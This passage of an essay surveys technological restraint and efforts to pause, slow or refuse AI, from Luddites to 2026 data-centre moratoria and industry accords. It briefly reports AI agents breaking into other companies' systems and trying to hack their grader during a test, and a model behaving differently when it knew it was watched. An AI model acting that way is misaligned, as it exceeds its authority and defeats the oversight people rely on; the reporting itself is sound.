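During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people volunteered for challenge trials. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, traces three major efforts to organise them. Researchers eventually ran one such trial, but by then regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

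In AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), Heninger estimated that challenge trials could have delivered vaccines two months sooner. He started from an estimate that the pandemic caused $10–22 trillion in losses and 1.1–1.4 million deaths in the United States. Spread evenly over 25 months, that comes to $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 deaths for two months. But when he compared deaths in the years before and after vaccines arrived, he got only about 20,000 for the same period. His rough worldwide total is trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a separate study that put the delay at one to eight months, so none of these numbers is very reliable.

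#### Who was tempted?

These sums are mostly losses to society, but a company or government has a reason to pursue a technology only if it can keep some of the gain. When a country replaces coal with nuclear power, for example, much of the benefit goes to people who breathe cleaner air, and the power company can't charge them for it. Geoengineering would also not have been worthwhile for most of those who might have tried it. Heninger found that a coastal city could protect itself about as cheaply with dikes, and that an oil company would gain little and might lose customers.

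Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions more by finishing its vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand for vaccines wasn't changing that fast. He can't tell whether the temptation in the three cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and he considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

I think the doubt is weaker for nuclear power than for the other two, because Germany and Italy gave up cheaper electricity for their own citizens, which their governments had good reason to want.

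### Refusals that failed

In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice, asked the city's ruler, the Doge, to act against the printing press. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* distinguishes two complaints in his appeal. As a monk, he objected that printers were selling indecent books so cheaply that even young girls could read Ovid. He also objected, as a scribe, that printers were ruining people who copied books by hand, work that earned money for many monasteries. The Doge ignored him. Few Venetians were scribes, and anyone who could read stood to gain from cheaper books.

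The Luddites were textile workers in the Midlands and north of England who smashed machines at night in the 1810s, usually in bands of fewer than a dozen. Early in 1812 one band broke into the house of George Ball, near Nottingham, beat him and destroyed five stocking frames. Ball was a framework-knitter and the frames were the ordinary tools of his trade, so it's hard to see the attack as a protest against machinery in general.

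The Luddites wanted to keep their livelihoods. Many had served seven-year apprenticeships in trades that the law had once protected, and they believed this entitled them to a living. Each new machine could match the output of many workers. The Luddites were right to worry, because for about three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose in Britain while wages and living standards did not.

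The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Lord Byron defended them in the House of Lords, but few others did. At most a few thousand Luddites were ever active, in an industry that employed as many as a million people. Transformer argues that they lost because so many more people stood to gain from cheap cloth. It predicts that opposition to AI will fail for the same reason, though it concedes that the lawyers, doctors and writers whom AI threatens outnumber the Luddites and have far more political influence.

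De Strata and the Luddites also opposed machines that already made money for their owners. The opponents of geoengineering had an easier task because nobody was selling it or relying on it yet.

### Technologies that nobody remembers

We can't tell from these cases how often restraint succeeds, because AI Impacts looked for successes and Suleyman drew mostly on technologies that had already spread. Milner and Solstad's twenty technologies have the same limitation as Suleyman's.

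Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because a technology that nobody built is easy to forget. Few people know that Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, also planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which was never built. Maas also mentions weather weapons, which the United States used in Vietnam and treaties later ended, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee cancelled. Many other cases may have left no public record. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists further candidates that the group hasn't yet investigated, including human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

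The opposite mistake is to count every cancelled project as restraint. Engineers drop many ideas because they would cost too much or wouldn't work. Nuclear-powered aircraft were both expensive and dangerous, and it's hard to say which led to their cancellation. Maas accepts that cost or technical failure explains some of his cases, but he thinks people use this explanation too freely. They assume that a state which gave up a technology must have thought it useless, and would otherwise have raced to build it.

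Suppose, for illustration, that people seriously consider 100 technologies, build 80 and drop 20. If records survive for only 8 of the 20, a historian will find that people dropped 8 out of 88, or 9%, when the true share is 20%. But if 15 of the 20 would never have worked, people refused only 5 of the 85 that would have, or 6%. The historian's 9% is therefore too low if restraint means dropping any technology, and too high if it means refusing one that would have worked.

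An abandoned technology can also come back. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. But *Death Dust*, a history of these weapons by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, begins with a recent idea for a nuclear-powered torpedo packed with radioactive waste.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

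Several conditions made restraint easier in the cases where it lasted. The table gives my reading of whether each condition holds for AI, drawing on Maas and Korzekwa.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| No profitable uses along the way | Geoengineering, which earns nothing while it is still at the research stage | No. Companies sell each generation of models while they develop the next |
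| Visible facilities | Nuclear power plants, which nobody can build in secret | Partly. Large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell from outside what they are computing |
| Few capable actors | Nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and a large state effort | Partly. Very few companies can work at the frontier, but others follow behind them |
| Strong norms among scientists | Geoengineering and challenge trials | Mostly no. Many AI researchers are worried, but building more capable models is a normal career |
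| Benefits that no single actor could capture | Geoengineering, and the health benefits of nuclear power | No. Developers charge for their models, and investors expect large profits |

Maas had his own doubts about restraining AI. He observed that states and companies had found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing in the meantime. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He thought these features were absent or weaker in AI, and that AI also lacked many of the features that had made certain weapons possible to ban. He wrote this in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and AI's earnings since then have strengthened his point about profit. He still wanted lawyers to study restraint, as a backup in case nobody finds a way to make advanced AI safe.

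Korzekwa also doubts that scientists could make AI taboo as they did geoengineering. Hardly anyone worked on geoengineering when they did so, whereas many people have already built their careers on AI. He has more hope for norms that back up regulation. Building a nuclear reactor without permission would be a scandal, and he thinks the world would be much safer if people felt the same way about building AI in defiance of the rules. Regulators would first have to define what they were forbidding, which is harder for AI than for a reactor.

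A country that only wants to keep a technology out of its own territory does not need most of these conditions. Italy closed its nuclear plants even though nuclear power was profitable and neighbouring France was building nuclear plants.

Preventing the most dangerous AI may require far more complete restraint than nuclear power did. The danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so Germany reduced the risk of an accident by closing its reactors, even though France kept its own. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, partial restraint like that on nuclear power would not be enough.

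## Could the development of more powerful AI be stopped or slowed?

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in 2000 that people should give up some technologies before anyone built them. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for Wired magazine, he worried that intelligent robots, engineered diseases and microscopic machines might copy themselves, so one accident or malicious person could do damage that nobody could contain. He proposed "relinquishment", in which scientists would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, much as the United States had given up biological weapons, and inspectors would check that they had stopped.

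Joy wanted to stop research, which is hard to police because people can do it in their heads. Later proposals mostly target the building of AI systems, because training a frontier model takes a huge computer that is easy to notice.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory paused. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares research on those weaker models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying and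 that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt the development of more powerful AI indefinitely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever made it, so every country has a selfish reason to prevent anyone from building one. An online supplement to the book, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, points out that governments already forbid private companies to enrich uranium without oversight, and that every US state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. Licensing hairdressers only shows that a state can obstruct a trade inside its own borders, which few people doubt. Uranium is a better comparison, because controlling it takes cooperation between countries that distrust one another.

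### Stopping new models while keeping the old ones

A halt to the development of more powerful AI could leave ChatGPT running. A company trains a model by running many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the result is a file of numbers that it can keep using indefinitely. Governments could therefore forbid new training runs above a certain size and leave existing models in service. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) makes this point in response to people who think slowing AI means shutting it down. Businesses could keep finding uses for existing models, and researchers could keep studying them. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* suggests that current models could support years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped.

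Governments would enforce the halt by monitoring advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Few other products have such a narrow supply chain. Governments could record who buys the chips, require owners of large clusters of these chips to register them, and inspect data centres.

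The inspectors would then have to work out what the chips were doing. From outside, a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering questions about recipes, as *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express puts it. Inspectors who can only count chips may have to shut down most large sites to be sure that nobody is training anything, but chatbots can keep running if inspectors can verify what each site is computing. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts this trade-off and proposes exceptions for medical AI with adequate oversight.

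It also proposes building chips and data centres so that regulators can turn them off quickly, as operators can with a nuclear reactor. This would help only if somebody noticed the danger in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there may be no warning.

### A limit that weakens every year

A ban on large training runs needs a numerical limit, such as a maximum amount of computation. Any fixed limit will restrict capability less each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall to 1/216 of its original amount in three years.

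Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 100,000 of today's chips for three months. The table shows how many of the same chips it would take to train the model in the same time in later years. The last column assumes that efficiency improves only threefold a year.

| Years from now | Chips needed at sixfold a year | Chips needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
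| 1 | 16,667 | 33,333 |
| 2 | 2,778 | 11,111 |
| 3 | 463 | 3,704 |
| 4 | 77 | 1,235 |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, so it would be very hard to hide. But anyone could hide 463 chips in an ordinary building, and newer chips would reduce the number further. If the computing power needed to train the dangerous model falls sixfold a year, a treaty limit set at a hundredth of today's requirement would prohibit training it for about two and a half years. After that, someone could train the model without breaking the treaty.

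The rate at which efficiency improves may change. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency improved at twice its old pace, it would grow 36-fold a year, and the hundredfold margin would last only about 15 months.

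A real halt would tend to slow these improvements, because companies find many of them by running experiments on large clusters, increasingly with the help of their newest models, and a halt could restrict both. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and stop people from publishing research on more efficient methods. They would also have inspectors monitor anyone with more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. In the example above, eight chips would be enough after more than five years of sixfold improvement, so this limit is less extreme than it sounds. The drawback is that governments would be restricting research itself, as Joy proposed, and monitoring far more people than the owners of giant data centres.

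An agreement between countries to limit the computation used for AI would be easiest to enforce in its first few years, when there would be much less to monitor. Two American companies dominate the frontier, according to Alberto Romero of The Algorithmic Bridge, and almost everyone who might catch up with them depends on the same few chip suppliers. The limit could give researchers several years to learn how to make more powerful systems safe, but it couldn't prevent those systems from being built forever.

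### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Amodei gave two reasons in September 2026 for wanting to slow AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test and that nobody had asked them to attack those companies. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

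He proposed three steps, which countries and companies needn't take strictly in order. In the first, every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with desks, badges and laptops, and check that it was training and guarding its models as it claimed. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, so he asked for a government waiver.

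The third step is coordination with China. According to the Indian Express, Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and then require tests of powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He considered a full global pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify. In the meantime, he thought the United States should keep advanced chips away from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. He expected that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate.

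In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, which would give people some time to examine the new model first.

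### Infeasible for whom?

Amodei's statement doesn't make clear whose pause he considers infeasible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes it to mean a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included everybody. If authoritarian states paused too, Amodei would no longer need to worry about them building more powerful AI first. His other reasons would remain, including his belief that companies can build AI safely, for which Mowshowitz finds no explanation.

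The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks it will be many years before anybody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If only the United States slowed down, China would catch up before the problem was solved. If China insisted on racing, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, also called for a pause in November, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

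The AI Futures Project's plan depends on a great deal of trust between the United States and Chinese governments. Semafor compared an earlier version, in which the two countries would pause together for a couple of years, to a fairy tale. Each country would hold back only if it was confident enough that the other was too, as in the game between two states with large expected losses.

Others doubt that China is as large an obstacle as Amodei thinks. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, says no other country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down alone. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. To demonstrate it, Amodei would need to explain which abilities China would lead in, by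 how much, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the common assumption that coordination is incredibly hard. Several of the people leading the race to build AI say it poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. If they all mean it, they have an unusually strong shared interest in stopping. This is a fair challenge to the company leaders, though an agreement among them wouldn't bind China or any company that entered the race later.

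### The companies agreed and the governments didn't

Within two days of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the same idea for weeks, and promised to let independent evaluators in. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

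OpenAI has also said that companies shouldn't make the decision. When Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option to pause, OpenAI argued in a report that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) compares this proposal with Amodei's. OpenAI would limit what AI can do, while Amodei's waiting period would limit how quickly companies use one model to build the next.

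President Donald Trump rejected the September plan and called fear of AI a "hoax". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his argument that the United States must keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. They might do so if they expected it to bankrupt their competitors instead. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

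The reaction in China was hostile too. The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The charge had some basis, since Amodei wanted China to join a slowdown while the United States tried to widen its lead. He spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The New Indian Express draws on the model by Roussel and colleagues to argue that he focused on the wrong measure. It argues that a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, so sharing evidence of dangerous incidents might persuade China more than taking away its chips.

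The US and Chinese governments have agreed on a small measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced it in September, and Amodei welcomed it. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it gives each side a way to learn about the other's accidents.

A speed limit would be much harder to agree on. Amodei's model was the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Countries can count missiles by satellite, but The New Indian Express points out that nobody has an instrument that measures how fast an AI system is improving itself. When countries banned nuclear tests in 1963, they left out underground tests because they couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. By the same reasoning, an early AI treaty would probably limit something visible, such as the number of chips at a site.

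Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but shouldn't be the person who decides. He objects most to the embedded evaluators. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas an AI company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Karpf also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud. According to Mowshowitz, the companies already limit what evaluators can see, giving them less access than an employee could have, partly to protect trade secrets.

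In his November essay, Amodei wrote that nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and he wanted the law to require evaluators at every frontier company. He also opposed using such a law to shield companies from lawsuits or to prevent states from passing stricter rules. Congress has not passed such a law.

### What the companies held back in 2026

With no law in place, any slowdown was up to the companies. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment, and it moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to these tasks. It said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied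 by January. As an experiment, it also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable.

The AI Futures Project estimated how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities. In its model, the six-week delay postponed them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. The gain is so small because Anthropic's other research continued, so its researchers could look for better methods in smaller experiments and use them when the big run began.

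The estimates suggest that restricting what a company does with its newest model gains more time than postponing one training run. If a company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and the longer wait is assumed to start in January 2027 and to cover every improvement to a model.

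Outsiders can't easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. In October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors in a filing about a delay of more than a month and presented it as a risk to the business. This makes the delay more believable, because a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in such a filing. But Anthropic's new products came out as usual in September and November, so customers wouldn't have noticed that it was slowing down.

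OpenAI also held back, pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours. It later released Astra even though the testers had said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it.

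The pause was commercially risky, because every week that a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole process.

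On December 3 the White House announced dates for these promises. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to set up the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they will keep their models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that the board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date to review compliance.

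Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) found no penalties in it and nothing about who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The auditors may find problems a company would rather not know about, but nothing in the Accord limits how fast the company may improve its models, so it could meet every deadline without slowing down.

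The US government had already used much stronger powers that year. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models for several weeks, as Fortune reported. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A president who opposed slowing AI down thus kept finished models off the market without a treaty or a new law, although neither company had to stop training its next model.

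## Can communities, institutions and individuals refuse AI that already exists?

Towns and counties across the United States were deciding whether to host the data centres that run existing AI models while the White House and the AI companies argued about how fast to develop new ones.

### Places that turn data centres away

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause large new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing discretionary permits for those that could use 50 megawatts or more. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the pause lasts until officials have studied how data centres affect the grid, water, air and neighbouring communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but her order sets no deadline.

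The order allows the more than 130 data centres already operating in New York to continue. It also allows projects whose applications the agency had accepted as complete before July 14, and projects that need only local permits. Data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine, education or certain kinds of research are exempt. In June the legislature had passed a stricter pause that starts at 20 megawatts. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill had not yet reached Hochul on December 2. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

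Hochul's stated reason was that ordinary New Yorkers shouldn't pay to upgrade the grid for data centres, which by May had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of demand. A data centre that covered its own costs might satisfy her, whatever it was used for. Senator Bernie Sanders's federal bill, by contrast, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI itself. Many voters seem to connect the two issues. In an exit poll described in CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*, most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed having a data centre in their community.

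Maine nearly acted before New York. Its legislature passed a statewide pause in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying it would disrupt jobs at a project already under way, according to Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). When four New Mexico legislators proposed a pause in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December, the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had promised to order one on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). One legislator who now supports a pause had earlier backed Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI in the south of the state. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the four, worries that legislators who switch sides in this way will weaken the rules that follow.

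Local governments have moved faster than the states. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August most states had at least one city or county that had acted to pause data centre construction. In North Carolina alone, more than 30 local governments have done so since February, according to the Carolina Journal. Even Loudoun County in Virginia has stopped taking new applications for a year. It has 245 data centres in operation or under construction, and ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* puts their contribution to the county's 2027 budget at $1.3 billion, or 40% of its revenue. Hughes's idea of momentum suggests that few places should find it harder to change course, though the county is keeping its existing data centres.

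Voters have been even more one-sided. By November 4, the day after the midterm elections, they had decided 47 local measures on data centres, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls, according to figures from the election-tracking site Ballotpedia cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Not all were bans. Ballotpedia (2026) counts both restrictions that voters approved and proposals they rejected that would have helped developers. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, voters merely gave themselves a say over tax incentives. People also tend to organise a vote where a project has already made them angry, so 46 out of 47 is a poor guide to national opinion. But the exit poll found large majorities against having a data centre nearby, including among Republicans.

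### What a moratorium stops

Most of the local measures are pauses lasting from a few months to about a year. Denton, Texas, chose 90 days. The Memphis council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then passed one of 135 days. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that a permanent ban on a lawful business would almost certainly fail in court, so officials stop taking applications while they write rules. In Monterey Park, California, however, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*.

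Even a pause on data centers can fail. Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt one, and a developer sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no power over zoning. The commissioners withdrew the pause two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees. Mondaq, which describes this case and others in North Carolina and California, suggests that developers should worry less about a pause than about the rules a government writes during it, because those rules will apply for much longer. Many of these governments adopted a pause to work out how to oversee the industry, which partly answers the objection in the title of Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

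The other common objection is that developers will build elsewhere. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina predicted that their state would lose data centres to Virginia, or even overseas. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank in the state, told the Carolina Journal that local pauses would have little effect because few places have all the reliable power, water and suitable land that a data centre needs. A pause changes nothing in a town where no developer wanted to build, and Boise, Idaho, for example, had no applications for very large data centres when it stopped allowing them.

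But if suitable sites are scarce, a developer who loses one will struggle to find another, so a refusal by a place like Loudoun County matters more. In late October Amazon gave up a large project there because the county authorities opposed it. If many of the best sites closed at once, companies would have to pay more or wait longer for computing power. Nobody has yet measured whether the pauses of 2026 have had that effect.

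A town without a data centre hasn't kept out AI, because its residents can still use ChatGPT, which sends their questions to computers in another county. A pause on building data centres can work very well to protect a town's water supply and electricity bills, but one town's pause does almost nothing to reduce the amount of AI in the world.

### Schools, toys and abandoned projects

The school bans in New York City and Los Angeles in September 2026 directly restrict the use of AI. A school district is well placed to do this because suppliers don't want to lose such a large customer. It also refuses on behalf of people who may disagree, including parents who want their children to learn with a chatbot. Some writing teachers refuse AI in their own classes whatever their district decides.

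States can also ban the sale of a product. In November Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys that contain AI chatbots. She also started Empire AI, a public research project with its own supercomputer in Buffalo (WAMC, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*, 2026). Banning chatbots in toys is consistent with funding AI research.

Companies and public agencies give up AI systems too, usually with less publicity. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used academic papers, journalism and industry reports to identify six kinds of reason for abandoning a system or never building it. They then searched a public database of AI incidents with 2,109 entries and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Finally, they surveyed 28 people who work on AI, who described 12 more abandoned systems.

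The table shows how many cases involved each kind of reason. Most cases involved more than one. Where a range appears, Chappidi and Singh's text and their own table give slightly different counts.

| Reason | Public incidents (91) | Survey cases (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Objections from users, staff, experts or the public | 45–48 | 6 |
| Law and regulation | 37–38 | 1 |
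| Problems in development, such as poor data or weak performance | 23–26 | 11 |
| Priorities and politics inside the organisation | 3–10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, skills or computing power | 4 | 6 |

The two columns differ largely because of where the cases came from. A system enters an incident database when somebody complains about it publicly, and 85% of those systems were already in use when their owners abandoned them. The survey also included projects that ended early without publicity. Twelve cases are far too few for reliable proportions, but they suggest that public controversies give a misleading picture of why AI projects end.

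They also suggest that many abandoned projects weren't refusals. A team that can't get the data it needs is more like a government that failed to build a bomb than like Sweden, which could have built one but chose not to. In three of the survey cases, the organisation found it cheaper or easier to have somebody else do the work. One of these organisations had been trying to build its own language model. Such an organisation gives up building AI but may keep using it.

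Abandoned systems also often continue in another form or place. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the rest of the algorithm. After Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, it continued to run them in Pittsburgh. Chappidi and Singh left cases like these out of their 91 cases.

Few of the people surveyed had any formal process for deciding whether to build an AI system. Five respondents described systems they thought their organisation should have dropped but didn't. One had warned a client that a tool for reading leases might make things up, but the client wanted AI anyway. For people in that position, arguing that a project costs too much may be more persuasive than arguing that it is unethical. Stanford researchers withdrew a language model called Alpaca after critics said it produced misinformation, but the university's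 spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

### Not using AI and not being subject to it

Individuals have some choice about using AI, but whether they are subject to it depends on employers, landlords, hospitals and anyone else who chooses to use it on other people. Someone who never opens a chatbot can still apply for a job and have software reject the application.

Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, found this difference in interviews with 17 people in the summer of 2024. One participant avoided AI when looking for work, hoping to set an example that employers would follow. This applicant feared that software would discard everyone who ticked a box to say they didn't drive, whereas a person might still call them for an interview. But avoiding AI didn't change how employers screened the application.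 Another participant said he didn't use AI, then remarked that the job sites had built-in algorithms he had never asked for.

Others fought back by using more AI. One pasted job advertisements into a program that listed the most frequent words, so she could repeat them in her cover letter. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for.

The applicant who wanted to set an example was unemployed and had applied for more than 20 jobs in a year. A participant who got a job without AI did so through an informational interview, with a relative's help on the résumé. Two people can't show how much applicants lose by refusing AI, but refusing is clearly easier for someone who can reach an employer without going through hiring software.

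Refusal also means something different for blind applicants. A sighted person who turns down an AI tool can still fill in the form by hand, but a blind person may be turning down a tool that never worked properly with their screen reader (software that reads a page aloud), which may not work with the form either. Imteyaz and colleagues therefore describe refusal in this group as often entangled with exclusion. But they heard only from applicants, who were sometimes guessing that AI had screened them.

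Artists face a different problem, because an AI company can train a model on their work whether or not they use AI themselves. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States in spring 2024. Eight never used generative AI, and only one used it more than rarely. Several objected that companies had trained their models on other people's art without permission. One felt guilty after asking ChatGPT to explain a technical idea.

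One artist had stopped posting their work online to keep it out of training data, and now showed it only in person. This is about as complete a refusal as an artist can manage, but they give up nearly all of their potential audience. Artists who stay online face suspicion instead. Viewers look for signs of AI, such as hands with too many fingers, and sometimes accuse people of using it when they drew every line themselves. One participant's friends had filmed themselves drawing to prove that the work was their own.

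Only one of the 15 artists made a living mainly from art. Most of the others could take their work offline without losing their main income. A freelance illustrator who finds clients online can't do that, and an employed artist may have even less choice. One participant expected managers to hand out AI tools and then allow two days for work that used to take a week. Taylor and colleagues invited artists regardless of their opinion of AI, but most of the volunteers disliked it, so the interviews are better evidence of how artists refuse than of how many do.

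### What would a right to refuse require?

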